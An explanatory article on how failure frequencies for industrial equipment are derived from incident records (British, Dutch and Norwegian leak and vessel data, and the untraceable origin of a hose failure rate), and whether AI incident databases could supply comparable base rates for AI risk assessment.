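# Failure-Frequency Databases and Whether AI Incident Records Could Supply Base Rates

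## What is a failure frequency, and why would anyone want one for AI?

A failure frequency is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as the number of leaks per storage vessel per year. Engineers use these figures in quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which combines how often each accident scenario is expected to occur with how much harm it would do. Regulators and industry bodies publish tables of failure frequencies for tanks, pipes, valves and pumps. AI has no such table. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system played a part in some harm, but whether these records could ever yield comparable figures is an open question.

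*Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* describes how De Blois calculated in 1926 how likely a falling crane load was to hit a worker. He put the chance of a sudden crane failure at 1 in 10,000. A worker who spends ten minutes of a ten-hour day under the load is there for one sixtieth of the time, so the combined chance is 1 in 600,000. Public policy came to depend on such calculations only much later. In the Netherlands, two events prompted this change. One was the 1974 explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, that a Dutch company partly owned, and the other was a 1975 dispute over whether to admit tankers of liquefied natural gas (LNG) to Rotterdam harbour.

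### From a leak to a number

When a vessel of pressurized chlorine cracks at a chemical works, gas escapes. Engineers call any such escape a loss of containment, whether the vessel leaks slightly or ruptures completely. The gas drifts with the wind, thins out, and can reach people in nearby houses.

An analyst who wants to know the risk has to answer a chain of questions: how often a vessel of this type leaks in this way, how fast the gas comes out, where the wind carries it and at what concentration, and what that concentration does to someone who breathes it for several minutes. The Dutch government published a handbook for each part of the work. The Yellow Book covers physical effects such as the spread of a gas cloud, the Green Book covers injury and damage, the Red Book covers failure probabilities, and the Purple Book of 1999 gives the rules for combining them. The analyst repeats the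 exercise for every scenario that matters and adds up the results:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (frequency × consequence)

The frequency itself is a division. If *n* is the number of failures on record and *T* is the exposure, the amount of opportunity for failures to occur, then the frequency is *n*/*T*. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry runs 5,000 vessels of one type and keeps records for 20 years. Its exposure is 100,000 vessel-years. If it has recorded 20 large leaks, then

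20 leaks ÷ 100,000 vessel-years = 0.0002 leaks per vessel-year.

A works with four such vessels should expect 0.0008 leaks a year, or one in 1,250 years. Say that the wind blows towards a certain house a quarter of the time, and that in one out of ten of those cases the gas arrives as a "dangerous dose". The term comes from HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. It means severe distress for everyone, hospital treatment for some and death for about 1%. The risk at the house is then

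0.0008 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.00002 a year,

or 20 chances per million per year, which British practice shortens to 20 cpm.

Now suppose that someone had misread the records and the true number of leaks was 2. With everything else in the calculation unchanged, the risk at the house falls to 2 cpm. A tenfold error in the frequency therefore produces a tenfold error in the risk. The Dutch history reports that uncertain parameters in the models of physical effects changed results by a factor of two to six, whereas the risks calculated by different research teams differed by orders of magnitude. It does not say how much each cause contributed to that spread, but it does say that the values chosen for failure probabilities largely determine the outcome of a QRA.

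### Counts, probabilities and trends

Several other quantities resemble a failure frequency but can't substitute for one. One is a raw count, such as the 20 leaks in the example, which would be alarming among 100 vessels but unremarkable among 5,000. The two are easy to confuse because people also use "frequency" to mean a count per year. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a short guide to reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, gives the example of about 1,500 workers a year who suffer a major injury from moving machinery in Great Britain. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the machines are unless we also know how many people work with them and for how long.

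A probability has no unit, cannot exceed 1 and applies to a stated trial or period, while a frequency has a unit and no upper limit. The expected number of leaks at the works with four vessels is 0.02 over 25 years. If leaks occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 0.0198. The two numbers are so close that engineers often use the words interchangeably. The numbers differ more when failures are common. A machine that fails three times a year on average has a probability of about 95% of failing at least once in the year.

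A trend shows whether failures are rising or falling, but not how frequent they are. If the industry doubles its number of vessels and leaks also double, the frequency of leaks per vessel stays the same. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) applies this point to AI. When reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more harms, or deployment may have doubled. A count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

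Trends can be accurate even when reporting is biased, as long as the bias stays constant, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this advantage. If operators report half of their leaks every year, a real halving of the leak rate still shows up as a halving. But the computed frequency is only half the true one, and so is every risk that an analyst calculates from it. The reports can therefore show whether leaks are becoming less frequent, but deciding how far from the plant to build a school requires the true frequency.

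### Decisions that rest on failure frequencies

HSE draws three contours around a hazardous site, where the risk of a dangerous dose is 10, 1 and 0.3 cpm, to mark off inner, middle and outer zones. Its advice on a proposed development depends on the zone and on how vulnerable the people there would be. It advises against ordinary housing only in the inner zone, against primary schools in the inner and middle zones, and against a large hospital or a football ground even in the outer zone. At 20 cpm, the house in the example lies in the inner zone, so HSE would advise against it. At 2 cpm it would lie in the middle zone, and HSE would not advise against it. The planning authority makes the final decision, but misreading the leak record would have changed the advice it received.

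Permits for the plant itself depend on similar assessments. A British site needs consent to hold hazardous substances above set quantities, and HSE advises on whether to grant it and on what conditions, such as limits on which substances the operator may store. Dutch policy is more formal. It sets a limit on the risk to an individual near a hazardous site, and the law prescribes one software program and one reference manual for calculating that risk, as van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues describe in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*.

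The amount worth spending on safeguards also scales with the frequency. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a plant that will run for 25 years, where an explosion with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values, which put a death at £1,336,800, eliminating the danger is worth £9,283. British operators must spend beyond break-even until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE considers a factor of more than ten unlikely in this case. A reasonable ceiling is therefore about £93,000. If the frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, the same factor would give a ceiling of about £930,000. HSE also warns that operators often have limited information about how frequent such events are, and tells them to check how much their conclusion depends on the frequency.

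Few plants have had enough accidents to calculate their own failure frequencies. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) observes that analysts mostly use a generic failure frequency, a figure published for a whole class of equipment. HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) treats its generic values as a starting point, which a specialist may raise or lower for a particular site.

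### What a base rate would do for AI

Statisticians call such a starting point a base rate. It is the frequency of an event in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their record to apply. The choice of class can greatly change the estimate. In HSE's 2017 figures, a single-walled refrigerated tank has a catastrophic failure rate of 40 cpm, while a double-walled one has a rate of 0.5 cpm, based partly on expert judgement. If the double-walled tank holds LNG, the rate drops to 0.05 cpm. An analyst who classes an LNG tank only as "refrigerated, double-walled" would therefore overestimate its failure rate tenfold relative to the LNG figure.

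The first use for an AI base rate would be as an input to risk models, some of which already have a term for it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits risk much as the leak calculation does, into the probability that a system fails and the probability that a failure causes harm, given how far the system acts without human control. Anyone applying the model has to supply the first probability.

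A base rate would also make risk thresholds testable. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) believes society regards an annual risk of death of 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". A government or company could adopt a similar limit for an AI system, but without a failure frequency nobody could tell whether the system met it.

Failure frequencies can also help show whether safeguards work. Mengesha and colleagues compare the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure. When more people use a system but harm per use falls, they label the case "mitigating" and take it as a sign that existing safeguards are working. That comparison requires only the ratio of two frequencies, but judging whether a safeguard is worth its price requires the frequency itself, as the explosion example shows. Insurers have a commercial interest in the same number, and Santoro reports that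 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims.

Three kinds of record might supply the figures:

- **Incident databases** collect published accounts of harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM). According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), AIID and AIAAIC curate their incidents directly, while OECD AIM clusters news reports. AIID held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports, in October 2025, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) records.
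- **Misuse reports and usage logs** come from the AI companies. The reports describe users whom a company caught doing something harmful, and the logs show how much use there was in total, so that together they hold something like a numerator and a denominator.
- **Near-miss records** cover events that could have led to harm but did not, such as a faulty action that a monitor stopped before the system carried it out. Aviation has long-standing confidential reporting of this kind. In AI, practice varies from one organisation to the next.

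### Four conditions for a usable frequency

Whether a failure frequency should be used in a risk calculation depends on four things.

A failure frequency needs a stable event definition, so that everyone who contributes to *n* counts the same thing every year. HSE treats any pipeline hole wider than 110 mm as a rupture. HSE's *Response to UKOPA Concerning their Issue paper* (2025), addressed to Britain's pipeline operators, defends placing a 130 mm hole at Palaceknowe in that category but accepts that no other event belongs there. If the threshold were 140 mm, the database would contain no ruptures. AI records define events even more loosely. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations,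 because some entries describe one person and others summarise a whole population of users.

A failure record can have gaps and still yield a frequency, as long as analysts know what share of failures is missing. If half of all leaks go unreported, they can double the count. But if the unreported share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the true count could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 10 times the recorded one. Public AI databases rely heavily on news reports, so they favour dramatic events. Mengesha and colleagues note that laws requiring companies to report AI incidents are still few and narrow.

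De Blois complained in 1926 that he lacked the "number of successful operations", and most of AI today lacks the same measure of exposure. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because their operators log miles. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* has to estimate exposure from the number of programmers who have bookmarked the relevant software on GitHub.

**Past cases similar to future ones.** HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2012) gives an example of this condition. A 1983 survey of British tanks for liquefied petroleum gas found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years. An update, which assumed that none had occurred by 1992 either, lowered the estimated rate to 0.94 cpm. HSE nevertheless kept its figure at 2 cpm, partly because 95% of the tanks held less than a tonne and larger ones might behave differently,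 even with the same fuel in the same country.

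## How are leak frequencies worked out from industry records?

The best-documented failure frequencies are for leaks on North Sea oil and gas platforms. Most come from HSE's Hydrocarbon Release Database (HCRD). After the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators report their leaks, and British operators have done so since October 1992. *Trends in Offshore Process Equipment Leak Frequencies* (Bain, 2021) counts 5,101 incidents up to the end of 2019. *Use of Historical Data to Provide Process Leak Frequency Estimates* describes the HCRD as the most common source of leak frequencies in Britain and the United States. Assessors often apply the figures to refineries and other onshore plants because they have nothing more specific.

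*Updated Leak Frequency Modelling Based on the UK Hydrocarbon Release Database* (Bain, 2017) sets out the whole calculation needed to turn leak reports into a frequency. It uses flange joints, the bolted connections between lengths of pipe, as the example.

### Which leaks count

Operators do not report every leak. *Interpretation of the HCR for QRA* (Richardson, 2008) describes rules that required them to report every release that ignited and every release of condensate or of mixed gas and liquid. They had to report any other leak only if it could have ignited or escalated, and a leak that set off an alarm met that test. A valve that gives off a few bubbles, within its specification, is not recorded. The number of recorded gas leaks peaks at release rates between 0.01 and 0.1 kg per second. It falls at lower rates because operators need not report harmless leaks and may never notice them,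 not because small leaks are rarer.

Bain began with the 4,656 incidents recorded by the end of 2015. Some entries contained obvious errors. In 163, the hole diameter was recorded as 999 mm, apparently a stand-in for "unknown", and in 49 the recorded hole was larger than the equipment it was in. After correcting these errors, he removed incidents for the reasons below, many of them for more than one reason.

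| Main reasons for removal | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Not on a fixed production installation | 391 |
| In a type of system left out of the equipment count, such as flares and vents | 1,226 |
| In a type of equipment with no count | 88 |
| Hole smaller than 1 mm | 827 |
| Almost no pressure in the system | 272 |
| Too small to be reportable under current rules | 1,270 |

This left 1,968 incidents, or 42% of the total. Several removals keep the numerator and denominator consistent. For example, nobody knew how long each mobile drilling rig had spent in British waters, so Bain could not count the rigs' equipment, and counting their leaks anyway would have inflated the frequency. He removed tiny holes and leaks at almost no pressure because they matter little to a risk assessment. His 2021 study examined trends, so he put both groups back and kept 50% of the incidents. The number of leaks used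 in a published frequency thus depends on what the analyst wanted the frequency for.

### Counting the flanges

HSE also keeps estimates of how much equipment is installed offshore. Some users noticed that the estimates had stopped changing around 2004, even though operators were still building platforms and modifying old ones. HSE had given operators more responsibility for updating the figures online, and many did not know this. The consultancy DNV GL, where Bain worked, produced better estimates. For flanges between 3 and 11 inches, the corrected count from about 2004 onwards is a third higher than the old one, which alone lowers the calculated leak frequency by a quarter.

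The leak frequency for flanges depends on what is counted as a flange. The HCRD counts flange faces, and each joint has two, so Bain halves the count to get the number of joints. An analyst who didn't would calculate a leak frequency per joint that was half the correct value.

The division itself is simple. Between 2006 and 2015, flanges of up to 3 inches had 18 relevant leaks. Another four leaks had no equipment type on record, so Bain assigned these flanges a proportional share of them, 0.22 of a leak. That makes 18.22 leaks in ten years, or 1.822 a year, among an average of 182,187 flanges:

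1.822 leaks per year ÷ 182,187 flanges = 0.00001 leaks per flange per year, or 10 cpm.

Flanges wider than 11 inches leaked only twice in the same decade, which gives 12 cpm. Bain considers two incidents too few and proposes extending the period backwards until it contains ten. For large flanges that means going back to July 2000, and the result is 39 cpm. But the longer period includes years when leaks of all kinds were more common, so he suggests an alternative. He multiplies the recent leak frequency for all flanges by the ratio of the large-flange frequency to the all-flange frequency over the whole record, which gives 23 cpm. The same database therefore gives three frequencies for the same equipment, and the highest is more than three times the lowest.

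### Frequency by hole size

A risk assessment also needs to know how large the leaks are. At a given pressure the release rate rises with the area of the hole, so a hole ten times as wide lets out gas about a hundred times as fast. Analysts plot how often a hole of a given diameter *or larger* occurs, and fit a curve to the points. Bain uses this formula:

F(d) = C × d^m + F_rup, for holes from 1 mm up to the diameter of the equipment.

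- F(d) is the number of leaks per flange per year from holes at least *d* millimetres wide.
- C sets the overall level of the curve.
- m is a negative number that sets how quickly the frequency falls as holes get wider.
- F_rup is an additional frequency for complete ruptures, which stops the curve from falling too low at the large end.

For holes wider than the equipment, F is zero. Bain chose the three constants by least squares, a standard method that minimizes the squared differences between curve and data. For flanges between 3 and 11 inches he obtained C = 0.000012, m = −0.73 and F_rup = 0.00000035. The frequency for a hole of at least 10 mm is then

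0.000012 × 10^(−0.73) + 0.00000035 = 0.0000026, or 2.6 cpm.

For a hole of at least 100 mm, the same sum gives 0.77 cpm. Almost half of that is F_rup, a constant fitted to the few large holes on record. Bain notes that quite different combinations of the constants can fit the data about equally well, especially for the largest flanges.

Norway has a similar model, PLOFAM, which Fossan and Sæbø (2018), in *Process leak for offshore installations frequency assessment model*, developed for the oil company Equinor. Its curve has the same shape, but both ends can vary with the diameter of the equipment, *D*:

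F(d, D) = (F₀ − α × F_D) × d^m + α × F_D

Here F₀ is the frequency of all leaks from holes of 1 mm or more, and F_D is the frequency of a hole as wide as the equipment. The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the share of F_D that goes into the second term. A higher α shifts leaks towards smaller holes. Once these values are set, they determine the exponent m, because the curve must equal F₀ at 1 mm and F_D at the full diameter.

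For a standard flange F₀ is 25 cpm whatever its size, α is 0.5, and

F_D = F₀ × (18 × D^(−1.45) + 0.005).

Fossan and Sæbø work through the example of a 4-inch flange on a gas line at 156 bar. The flange is 101.6 mm wide, which gives an F_D of 0.68 cpm and an m of −0.93. A 2.2 mm hole releases 0.1 kg per second, and holes at least that wide have a frequency of 12 cpm. A 38 mm hole releases 30 kg per second, and holes at least that wide have a frequency of 1.2 cpm. By Richardson's rule of thumb, a leak below 0.1 kg per second is unlikely to pose a serious explosion hazard in a naturally ventilated area, while one above 1 kg per second can form a substantial flammable cloud.

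Bain's curve gives about 7 cpm for the smaller hole and 1.2 cpm for the larger. The two models, fitted mainly to different countries' leaks, agree closely for the leaks with the worst consequences. But Fossan and Sæbø also consulted the British data on how leaks divide between large and small, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the models were fully independent.

### From one flange to a platform

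To calculate the expected number of leaks at a plant, the analyst counts each type of equipment on the piping drawings, multiplies each count by the leak frequency for that type and adds the results. The count for pipes is their length in metres, and the count for temporary hoses is the number of times the crew uses them.

Suppose, with an invented equipment list, that one section of a platform has 1,000 flanges and 300 valves, all 4 inches wide and holding the gas from the example above. In PLOFAM a valve of this size has a frequency of 57 cpm for leaks of at least 0.1 kg per second and 2.3 cpm for leaks of at least 30 kg per second. The section's expected leaks are then

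at least 0.1 kg/s: 1,000 × 12 cpm + 300 × 57 cpm = 0.029 a year, or one in 34 years;

at least 30 kg/s: 1,000 × 1.2 cpm + 300 × 2.3 cpm = 0.0019 a year, or one in about 530 years.

A complete Norwegian installation averages about 0.1 leaks a year above 0.1 kg per second. PLOFAM reproduces this average, but this is not an independent test, because Fossan and Sæbø adjusted the model's constants until it gave the 104 leaks of more than 10 kg recorded across all 86 installations that had operated between 2006 and 2017. Predictions for individual installations correlate with their records but are often far off, as expected for a model that does not account for maintenance, training or work culture. Fossan and Sæbø regard the model as much less valid for a single component than for a complete process system, so the figure for one flange is best treated as an intermediate step in the calculation.

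### Which years to use

The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) publishes the most widely available set of curves in report 434-01, part of its *Risk assessment data directory* (2019). The report covers process equipment on offshore platforms and on onshore sites that handle hydrocarbons. DNV GL derived the current edition's frequencies from the HCRD, with one set for 1992 to 2015 and another for 2006 to 2015. Bain's flange figures predate that edition but cover the same two periods, and they show how much the frequencies depend on the period chosen.

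| Flange size | 1992–2015 | 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 inches | 27 cpm | 10 cpm |
| 3 to 11 inches | 50 cpm | 16 cpm |
| Over 11 inches | 71 cpm | 12 cpm |
| All flanges | 37 cpm | 12 cpm |

An assessor who uses the whole period would predict three times as many flange leaks as one who uses the last ten years. For current equipment, the recent figure is the better estimate as long as the improvement lasts. People in the industry attribute the improvement to better procedures for tightening flanges, although Bain calls this evidence anecdotal. Flanges are an extreme case. When Bain extended the analysis to 2019, the leak frequency for centrifugal pumps over the last ten years was 70% below their average for the whole period, while reciprocating pumps had barely improved. The overall frequency had stopped falling, and leaks from flexible pipes were becoming more common.

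Both IOGP sets take the proportions of small and large holes from the whole period, because ten years contain too few large ones. This assumes that the mix of hole sizes stayed constant, but it has changed. In Britain, reported minor leaks increased until 2003 while major ones declined. In Norway, large leaks make up a higher share than they did in the 1990s, mainly because small leaks have become much less frequent. Combining a recent total with the whole-period mix could therefore overestimate or underestimate the frequency of the leaks that contribute most to the risk.

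### Where the records run thin

Large leaks are so rare that much of the curve beyond a few centimetres is extrapolated. Norwegian installations had three leaks above 100 kg per second between 2001 and 2017, one of them above 300. Fossan and Sæbø tested the effect of two more such leaks occurring "tomorrow", one of them above 300 kg per second. The share of leaks above 10 kg per second would rise by up to a factor of two, and they conclude that even this would not invalidate their model, PLOFAM. This suggests that the model is stable, but it also means the data could not distinguish it from a model with twice the frequency of large leaks.

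Extrapolation can also predict leaks that a machine's design rules out. When Richardson examined the HCRD, it contained only one gas leak from a centrifugal compressor with a hole wider than 13 mm, and that leak happened because someone had opened the equipment during maintenance. Some of the smaller leaks come from the compressor's seals. A solid metal seal behind the main one limits any seal leak to the equivalent of a hole about 10 mm wide, but a curve fitted to the small seal leaks would continue past 10 mm and predict larger ones.

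Leaks from instruments on pipes show a second peak in frequency at hole sizes of 7 to 13 mm, because a typical instrument is connected by a tube of about 10 mm that can snap or pull out of its connector. A smooth curve drawn through that peak overestimates the frequency of larger holes. Since a plant may have hundreds of instruments, the error can lead operators to spend money on a hazard that does not exist.

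Some types of equipment have no recorded leaks from which to estimate a frequency. PLOFAM includes tanks at atmospheric pressure, although neither the Norwegian nor the British data provided a frequency for them. Fossan and Sæbø recommend treating these tanks as slightly pressurized process vessels. This is an engineering judgement, but it appears in the same table as frequencies fitted to dozens of leaks.

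The combined effect of such choices can be large. Before PLOFAM, Norwegian assessors used a model fitted to British leaks from 1992 to 2010. Applied to Norwegian installations for 2006 to 2017, it predicts about three times as many small leaks as were recorded and ten times as many large ones. Fossan and Sæbø attribute this to the decline in leaks since the 1990s, the outdated equipment count and a deliberate margin of caution for large holes. The difference affects design, because how strong a blast wall must be depends on the estimated frequency of explosions. Under PLOFAM and its companion ignition model, some parts of a platform may have no explosion load to design for.

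### A shared record for gas installations

Operators of onshore gas networks long used offshore frequencies because they had none of their own. Nine British and European companies have since pooled their records in a database called AGIFF (Above Ground Installation Failure Frequencies), described in *New International Failure Frequency Database for High Pressure Gas Installations* (Acton, Humphreys and colleagues, 2021). It starts in 2012, and the companies agreed on the definitions before counting anything.

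An incident is "Significant" if it caused a hazard, typically a fire, an explosion or flying debris. It is "Notable" if it could have caused one, which in practice means a sudden release of at least 500 kg of gas outdoors or 10 kg indoors. The companies then held a workshop to settle doubtful cases, using real incidents. They decided, for example, that an injury makes an incident Significant only if fire, blast or debris caused the injury, so hearing damage from the noise of escaping gas does not count.

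Exposure is measured in years of operation of a "functional unit", such as a metering station. A site that both meters gas and lowers its pressure counts as two units. From 2012 to 2018 the companies accumulated 233,809 unit-years and 72 incidents:

72 incidents ÷ 233,809 unit-years = 0.00031 a year, or one in about 3,200 years of operation.

The paper's more prominent figure, about one incident per 77,000 years, covers only the three Significant incidents. The average also combines types of unit with very different frequencies. Pressure-reduction stations made up less than a quarter of the units but had 41 of the 72 incidents, so their frequency is about two and a half times the average. Applying offshore frequencies to these stations would have given 182 leaks, even excluding holes of 5 mm or less.

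### What the figures depend on

British regulations require offshore operators to report leaks, so the HCRD can include leaks that never became public. The gas companies joined AGIFF by agreement, but they aligned their thresholds with the same British regulations. Applying shared definitions consistently takes continuing work. After HSE introduced a new reporting form around 2016, many entries had no equipment type or one that was not on the official list, so Bain had to distribute them among the categories in proportion to the other entries.

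Counting equipment is laborious, and those who did it found ways to limit the work. Fossan and Sæbø took the counts for 79 Norwegian installations from risk assessments that operators had already commissioned, and estimated the counts for another 11 from similar platforms. The AGIFF companies chose functional units because many of them would probably not have taken part if they had to count every valve and flange. Their frequency is therefore the same for a small station and for one with twice as many valves.

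In Britain the equipment count has lapsed again. The figures that Bain had in 2021 ended in 2015, and he assumed that the amount of equipment was the same in 2019. If operators dismantled platforms faster than they built them over those years, there was less equipment than he assumed, and the true leak frequencies were higher than he calculated.

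## Where did the Purple Book's failure frequencies come from?

The Purple Book's failure frequencies are much harder to trace than the offshore leak frequencies, which an analyst can trace back to counts of leaks and flanges. The values for pressure vessels come from surveys of steam equipment from the 1960s and 1970s, which experts adjusted to suit chemical plants. The value for loading hoses comes from a textbook that gives no data. In 2009 both became part of the Bevi manual, the Dutch reference manual for calculating risks to people around hazardous sites.

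### From steam vessels to chlorine tanks

Pressure vessels rarely burst, so estimating how often they do requires records from many vessels. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Germany carried out large surveys in the 1960s and 1970s. *A Pooled Knowledge Basis on Pressure Equipment Failures to Improve Risk Management* (Bragatto, Ansaldi and Delle Site, 2013) describes a 1988 review by Bush that compared eight national studies. Each study followed between 10,000 and 100,000 pieces of equipment for ten years or more, and together they covered about three million vessel-years.

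The Dutch values draw on two of the early surveys, Phillips and Warwick (1969) and Smith and Warwick (1974). *The major accident failure rates project* (Bellamy, Lisbona and colleagues, 2012) summarizes what happened to the figures afterwards, relying largely on the historical review in *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA*.

The first step was the COVO study of 1981, a risk analysis of six hazardous installations in Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam. The study estimated a catastrophic failure frequency of 0.925 cpm for chlorine vessels. This figure was based on surveys that had counted real failures, but the surveys were about the pressure circuits of nuclear reactors and covered mostly steam vessels, with few from the process industry, so experts adjusted the result. At 0.925 cpm, three million vessel-years would contain about three catastrophic failures, so the adjustment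 could easily affect the estimate more than the count did.

The next step was to divide the frequency between two scenarios. In one the vessel releases its whole contents at once, and in the other it empties over ten minutes. The distinction matters because a sudden release forms a single large cloud, while a slower one feeds a longer, thinner plume. In Dutch practice, each scenario has a frequency of 0.5 cpm.

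The Flemish government uses the same even split. Its background document, *Achtergrondinformatie Handboek Faalfrequenties 2009* (2009), bases the split on two instantaneous releases in a later report by Smith and Warwick, from 1981. One was clearly a rupture, and the other looked more like an outflow over ten minutes. One more release would have changed the split from 50–50 to about 67–33, in either direction.

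In 1994 the Dutch provinces, through their association IPO, issued guidance that added another assumption by capping the duration of any release at 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. The cap is not a failure frequency, but it enters the same calculation and can change the result considerably for toxic liquids. RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, maintains the calculation rules and recently looked for the reason behind the cap. The 1994 guidance gives none, according to RIVM's *Verslag Praktijkgroep Instrumenten Omgevingsveiligheid* (2026), the minutes of a meeting with users of the rules. The cap may rest on an assumption that the fire brigade would stop the leak by then, but people whom RIVM interviewed considered this often unrealistic. RIVM is considering a default of one hour, which would raise the calculated risk for some substances.

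The Purple Book followed in 1999. Its frequencies came from discussions between government representatives and permitting authorities. According to Bragatto and colleagues, the participants often combined old data with expert judgement. The Bevi manual of 2009 gives a pressure vessel 0.5 cpm for each of the two large releases and 10 cpm for a leak through a 10 mm hole. The leak is exactly ten times as frequent as the two large releases together, which looks more like the result of a rule of thumb than of counting failures.

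Pasman (2011), in *History of Dutch process equipment failure frequencies and the purple book*, repeated the earlier criticism that the underlying surveys contain few process vessels. He suggested that chemical plants follow the example of the nuclear and offshore industries, which had gathered their own failure data.

### The search for the hose value

Tankers load and unload through flexible hoses, and a hose that breaks can release a large amount of liquid in a short time. An internal guideline at the consultancy DNV gave frequencies of 40 leaks and 4 ruptures per million hours of use for hoses on ships carrying LNG. In 2015 one of its staff tried to trace these figures to their source. DNV's *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency* describes the search, in which each document cited an older one.

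| Document | Value per million hours | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Bevi manual (2009) | 4 ruptures, 40 leaks | Purple Book |
| Purple Book (1999) | 4 ruptures, 40 leaks | COVO study |
| COVO study (1981) | 4 ruptures if lightly stressed, 40 if heavily stressed | Welker; Jacobs |
| Welker (1976) | 20 ruptures, with a range of 4 to 40 | Green and Bourne; Siccama; engineering judgement |
| Green and Bourne (1972) | 4 failures if lightly stressed, 40 if heavily stressed | "Past experience" |
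| Jacobs (1971) | 4.12 failures | None |

The Purple Book took its rupture frequency from the COVO study's value for lightly stressed hoses. The study's value for heavily stressed hoses is ten times as high. The leak frequency is based only on the Dutch government's assumption that leaks occur ten times as often as ruptures. The Purple Book applied these frequencies to road tankers and rail wagons and used a different source for ships, but the Bevi manual extended the hose frequencies to ships.

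The COVO study cited Welker, who had analysed the transfer of LNG from ships. Welker had little experience with LNG to draw on, so he used general figures for equipment on land and recommended doubling them for ships. One of his sources, a paper by Siccama, was irrelevant because it contains no hose frequencies, only an estimate that storage tanks around Rotterdam had one serious incident per 3,000 tank-years.

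Welker's main source was a reliability textbook by Green and Bourne, who worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. It lists hoses among pneumatic and hydraulic components and says that the figures come from past experience, but does not say whose. It also does not confirm that "failure" means a rupture. For pneumatic and hydraulic components in general, the book attributes 80% of failures to leaks and 20% to blockages, which leaves the share of ruptures unclear.

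The remaining source was an article by Jacobs in a quality-control magazine. Jacobs illustrated a method of reliability analysis with a domestic washing machine and assigned its "hoses & joints" a failure rate of 4.12 per million hours, without giving a source. Green and Bourne's lower figure may come from this article, but that is only a guess based on how close the two numbers are.

The search therefore ended without a count of failures or hoses. DNV concludes that the rupture frequency comes either from washing machines or from an unknown source in the nuclear industry, in both cases from the 1960s or earlier. It also suggests that people may have trusted the value more because its origin was so hard to see. The Bevi manual's reference to the Purple Book looks like evidence, and it took a microfiche and a visit to the British Library to find out that there was none.

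### Dutch and British values compared

British values have a similar history. HSE derived many of its generic rates in the early 1980s to assess chlorine plants and later extended them to other equipment. Its figures for chlorine vessels come from a document that is no longer public, and those for small pipes come from a confidential comparison of 22 sources. Bellamy and colleagues report that HSE's specialists used various methods to average sources that differed by orders of magnitude.

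The two countries nevertheless arrived at different failure frequencies. The table gives their values for one pressure vessel, in chances per million (cpm). The British values are for chlorine vessels.

| Type of failure | Dutch default | HSE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contents at once | 0.5 | 2 |
| Whole contents in ten minutes | 0.5 | – |
| 50 mm hole | – | 5 |
| 25 mm hole | – | 5 |
| 13 mm hole | – | 10 |
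| 10 mm hole | 10 | – |
| 6 mm hole | – | 40 |
| **Total** | **11** | **62** |

The Dutch total adds up three types of failure, and the British total adds up five.

HSE's total is 5.6 times the Dutch one, but most of the difference comes from small holes. HSE has a separate category for 6 mm holes, with a frequency of 40 cpm, while the smallest hole in the Dutch table is 10 mm wide. Without that category, HSE's total is 22 cpm, twice the Dutch figure. The failures that matter most to people living nearby are those that release the whole contents. HSE's frequency for these is 2 cpm, which is twice the Dutch value if one counts both large releases in the Dutch table, and four times as high if one counts only the sudden one.

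The two countries' figures also cover different causes. The Dutch defaults leave out failures due to external impact, corrosion and operating error, on the assumption that the operator controls these. HSE includes external hazards in its catastrophic failure rate, but that rate is only 2 cpm, so external hazards can explain at most 2 cpm of the 51 cpm difference between the totals.

Corrosion and operating error could explain more, but neither table shows how much. Bellamy and colleagues examined Dutch accidents at major hazard sites in 2008 and 2009 and found six in which the body of a pipe had failed. Corrosion caused three, metal fatigue caused one, and the other two resulted from temperatures or pressures outside the normal operating range. Six pipe failures are too few to correct a frequency for vessels, but they suggest that a frequency that excludes corrosion and operating error could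 leave out most failures.

The rest of the gap reflects judgement. HSE's specialists had to choose how to average sources that disagreed widely, and the COVO figure behind the Dutch values included expert adjustments. Nobody can divide the remaining difference precisely between definitions and judgement, because neither country published the intermediate steps.

Evidence on which country's frequencies are more accurate is mixed. According to Bellamy and colleagues, Nussey compared HSE's values for chlorine and LPG vessels with incident data and other sources in a 2006 review and found them sound. Bragatto and colleagues compared several national sets with five years of inspection results for 46,000 pieces of pressure equipment in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. The results seem to support the higher British frequencies, whereas early national figures for small LPG tanks suggest lower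 ones. But the Emilia-Romagna count of small failures includes serious defects that inspectors found before anything leaked, and the region had too few catastrophic failures to compare.

### False precision

A number has false precision if it is stated more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. For example, the COVO study's 0.925 cpm is given to three digits, as if it could be distinguished from 0.93, although it came from a different type of equipment and an expert's adjustment. The figure of 4.12 failures per million hours for a washing machine hose is another example.

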